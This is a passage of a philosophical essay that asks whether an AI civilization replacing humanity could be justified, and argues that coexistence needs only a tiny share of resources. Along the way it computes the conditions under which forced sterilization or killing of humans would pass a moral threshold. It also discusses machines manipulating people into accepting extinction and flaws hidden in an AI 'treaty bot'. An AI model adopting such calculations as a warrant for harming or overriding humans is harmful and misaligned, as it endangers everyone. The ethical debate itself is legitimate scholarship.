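A threshold compares the harm an act does with the good it achieves, while the necessity condition compares the act with its alternatives. Uniacke (2023), in *In Defence of Necessity*, argues against merging the two requirements, including when someone does harm as the lesser evil. In criminal law, according to *Justification*, an encyclopedia entry on legal defences, a person who pleads necessity must likewise have chosen the least harmful option, and the defence is weaker if he created the situation himself. Both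 limits would count against a developer who built machines that could survive only by killing us.

The stakes therefore can't be the whole value of an AI civilization. They are the difference that replacing us makes:

*S = V(replacement) − V(best alternative)*

The best alternative to replacing us would be a civilization that grew up beside us, but it would contain different minds from one that replaced us. *Killing and Rescuing* describes a standard view on which a killing is unnecessary only if there is another way to save the same people from the same threat. Someone who holds that view might argue that coexistence is not a real alternative, because it benefits different minds. The article argues instead that a chance to rescue different people can sometimes make killing unnecessary. The case for this is even stronger when nobody needs rescuing, because if the reason for killing us is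 that happy minds should exist, it can't matter which happy minds they are.

### Sharing the world with digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources between humans and digital minds that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than we do: giving humans everything, giving digital minds everything, or giving digital minds 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. For a utilitarian who adds up well-being, the third division is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving digital minds everything. For an ordinary human, it may be more than 90 per cent as desirable as humans getting everything, because advanced AI would make even a tiny share enormously valuable. Shulman and Bostrom recommend aiming for the third division, partly as a hedge against moral error.

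In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest some minimum shares. They think the strongest case is for guaranteeing everybody at least a fantastically good life. They see a weaker case for giving each person a quadrillionth of all accessible resources, and an even weaker one for letting humanity control about 10 per cent of them.

The harder problem is keeping such an agreement once machines are much more powerful than we are. Bostrom and Shulman note that if wars and seizures of property kept happening at their historical rate, but on the timescale of digital minds, a person would have to live through an implausibly large number of them in a normal lifetime. One remedy they suggest is a "treaty bot", an AI system built to enforce an agreement permanently. Both sides would have to trust it, and the less sophisticated side might not notice a flaw that the other had hidden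 in it.

Another remedy is to design most digital minds to want to respect human rights and property. This looks uncomfortably like engineering their consent. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers must give a new mind some preferences, so they may as well choose good ones. A machine that manipulated us into accepting extinction, by contrast, would be replacing wishes we already had.

The machines might also complain that the division is unfair. Suppose 10^23 digital minds, each using 20 watts, shared their power equally with 8 billion humans. Each of us would get about 20 watts, but a human body needs roughly 100 watts from food alone, so we would starve. Keeping us alive would require an unequal division, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. It need not, because we already spend more on people with expensive needs, including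 the elderly and the disabled. They also argue that limits on copying could be fair. If humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, we would surely restrict how often we did it.

Balistreri considers separation instead, with humans in reserves on Earth or settlements on other planets. He points out that these humans would lose the benefits of working with machines. Forcing people into a reserve would also infringe their rights, though much less seriously than killing them. Another option is not to build the machines. Shulman and Bostrom cite Nicholas Agar's argument that we have reason not to create beings whose claims to scarce resources would override ours.

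### The last billionth

Suppose the available resources would support 10^30 digital lives. The next table shows how many of these lives would never begin if humans permanently kept various shares of the resources.

| Share that humans keep | Digital lives forgone | Lives forgone per living human |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 10^29 | 1.25 × 10^19 |
| 0.01 per cent | 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^16 |
| A quadrillionth for each person | 8 × 10^24 | 10^15 |
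| A billionth in total | 10^21 | 1.25 × 10^11 |

If humans keep a billionth of the resources, coexistence secures 99.9999999 per cent of the value. Judged as a proportion, that is surely enough of the good, and killing us is unnecessary. But the shortfall is still 10^21 lives, or 125 billion for each of us, which is far above the threshold of a million. If those lives count one for one, coexistence doesn't defeat the argument for replacement.

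Shrinking our share further doesn't help much. A million lives spread over ten million centuries average a tenth of a digital person alive at any time, and would use about two watts. To keep the number of forgone lives below the threshold, each of us would have to live on that much power, a tenth of what a human brain uses.

But these totals are based on humans keeping their share for ten million centuries, and the 8 billion people now alive will need it for only about one. Letting them live out their lives on a billionth of the resources would forgo 10^14 digital lives, or 12,500 per person, which is well below the threshold of a million for killing. So even someone who counts lives that never begin could not justify killing the living just to get their resources, if he could wait for them to die. He could justify forcibly sterilizing them, because that would gain nearly all of the 10^21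 lives, or about 125 billion per person, which is far above the threshold of 100,000 for forced sterilization. If the threshold for killing were 1,000 lives, he could justify killing them too.

A defender of replacement might also argue that humans are dangerous. If there were a one-in-a-trillion chance that the people now alive would destroy a future civilization of 10^30 lives, killing them would save 10^18 expected lives, or 125 million for each person killed. If such small chances count, counting forgone lives toward the threshold makes it very hard for any humans to be safe from justified killing.

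### Proportion or total

Bostrom suggested turning the rest of the accessible universe into pleasure and keeping the Milky Way for ourselves. He thought a superintelligent AI could then achieve a "nearly-as-great good (in fractional terms)" while sacrificing much less of our well-being. Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, objects that the choice affects only the Milky Way, so what happens in other galaxies is irrelevant. The choice might be between 10^24 beings who thrive and 10^45 who are even happier. He thinks that if pleasure is what matters, choosing the smaller number would be far more immoral than anything anyone has ever done. He compares the appeal to fractions to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. But he shares Bostrom's preference for keeping the Milky Way and admits that the argument from fractions might tempt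 him too.

Häggström is right that a loss doesn't become smaller because there is a lot of value elsewhere. As a proportion of the total, the 8 billion people now alive would be negligible too, and so would the people in the city threatened by the bomb. A defender of coexistence would have to measure the lives we forgo as a proportion and the people we kill in absolute numbers, and would need a reason for the difference.

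His comparison with murder suggests that the 10^21 minds don't count because they are forgone goods, not because they are a small fraction. A murder victim loses his life, and the survival of everyone else does not restore it. If humans keep a billionth of the resources, the 10^21 minds never exist, so nobody loses a life.

Measuring a loss as a proportion does make sense when one individual bears it. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to conflate a single being whose interests outweigh ours with a large number of beings who outweigh us together. If one enormous machine owned everything, giving us a billionth would hardly affect it. If existing minds shared the loss equally, each would lose only a few seconds of life, as in the earlier case of our sunlight. The loss is close to 10^21 whole lives only if the resources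 would otherwise be used to create new minds.

Coexistence may seem to take so little from AIs that it would be outrageous for them to demand our deaths. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, warns against relying on this. He compares asking a superintelligence to spare Earth's share of the sunlight with asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault would refuse. This prediction about how machines would behave may well be correct, but it doesn't show that they would be permitted to kill us. Arnault's right to keep his $77 doesn't include a right to kill someone for another $77. We also already live on Earth, so a machine that left us our sunlight would not be giving us something of its own.

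If Yudkowsky's prediction is correct, though, humanity can't coexist with such a machine, so the best alternative would be to build a different machine or none. Someone who built a machine that humanity couldn't coexist with, and then argued that humanity had to die, would have created that necessity himself.

Coexistence with humans would take very few resources, which undermines the premise that the value of an AI civilization can be secured only by replacing humanity. A successionist who wants consciousness to spread through the universe can have almost everything he wants while humans stay on Earth. To defend killing them, he has to argue for the last billionth of what he wants, and most people will find that demand monstrous. He can reply that this billionth could support 10^21 lives, far more than all the human lives so far, and that it is reasonable to want them. He has a point if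 never creating those lives counts as a loss, but otherwise the demand is unjustified regardless of how little sunlight humans need.
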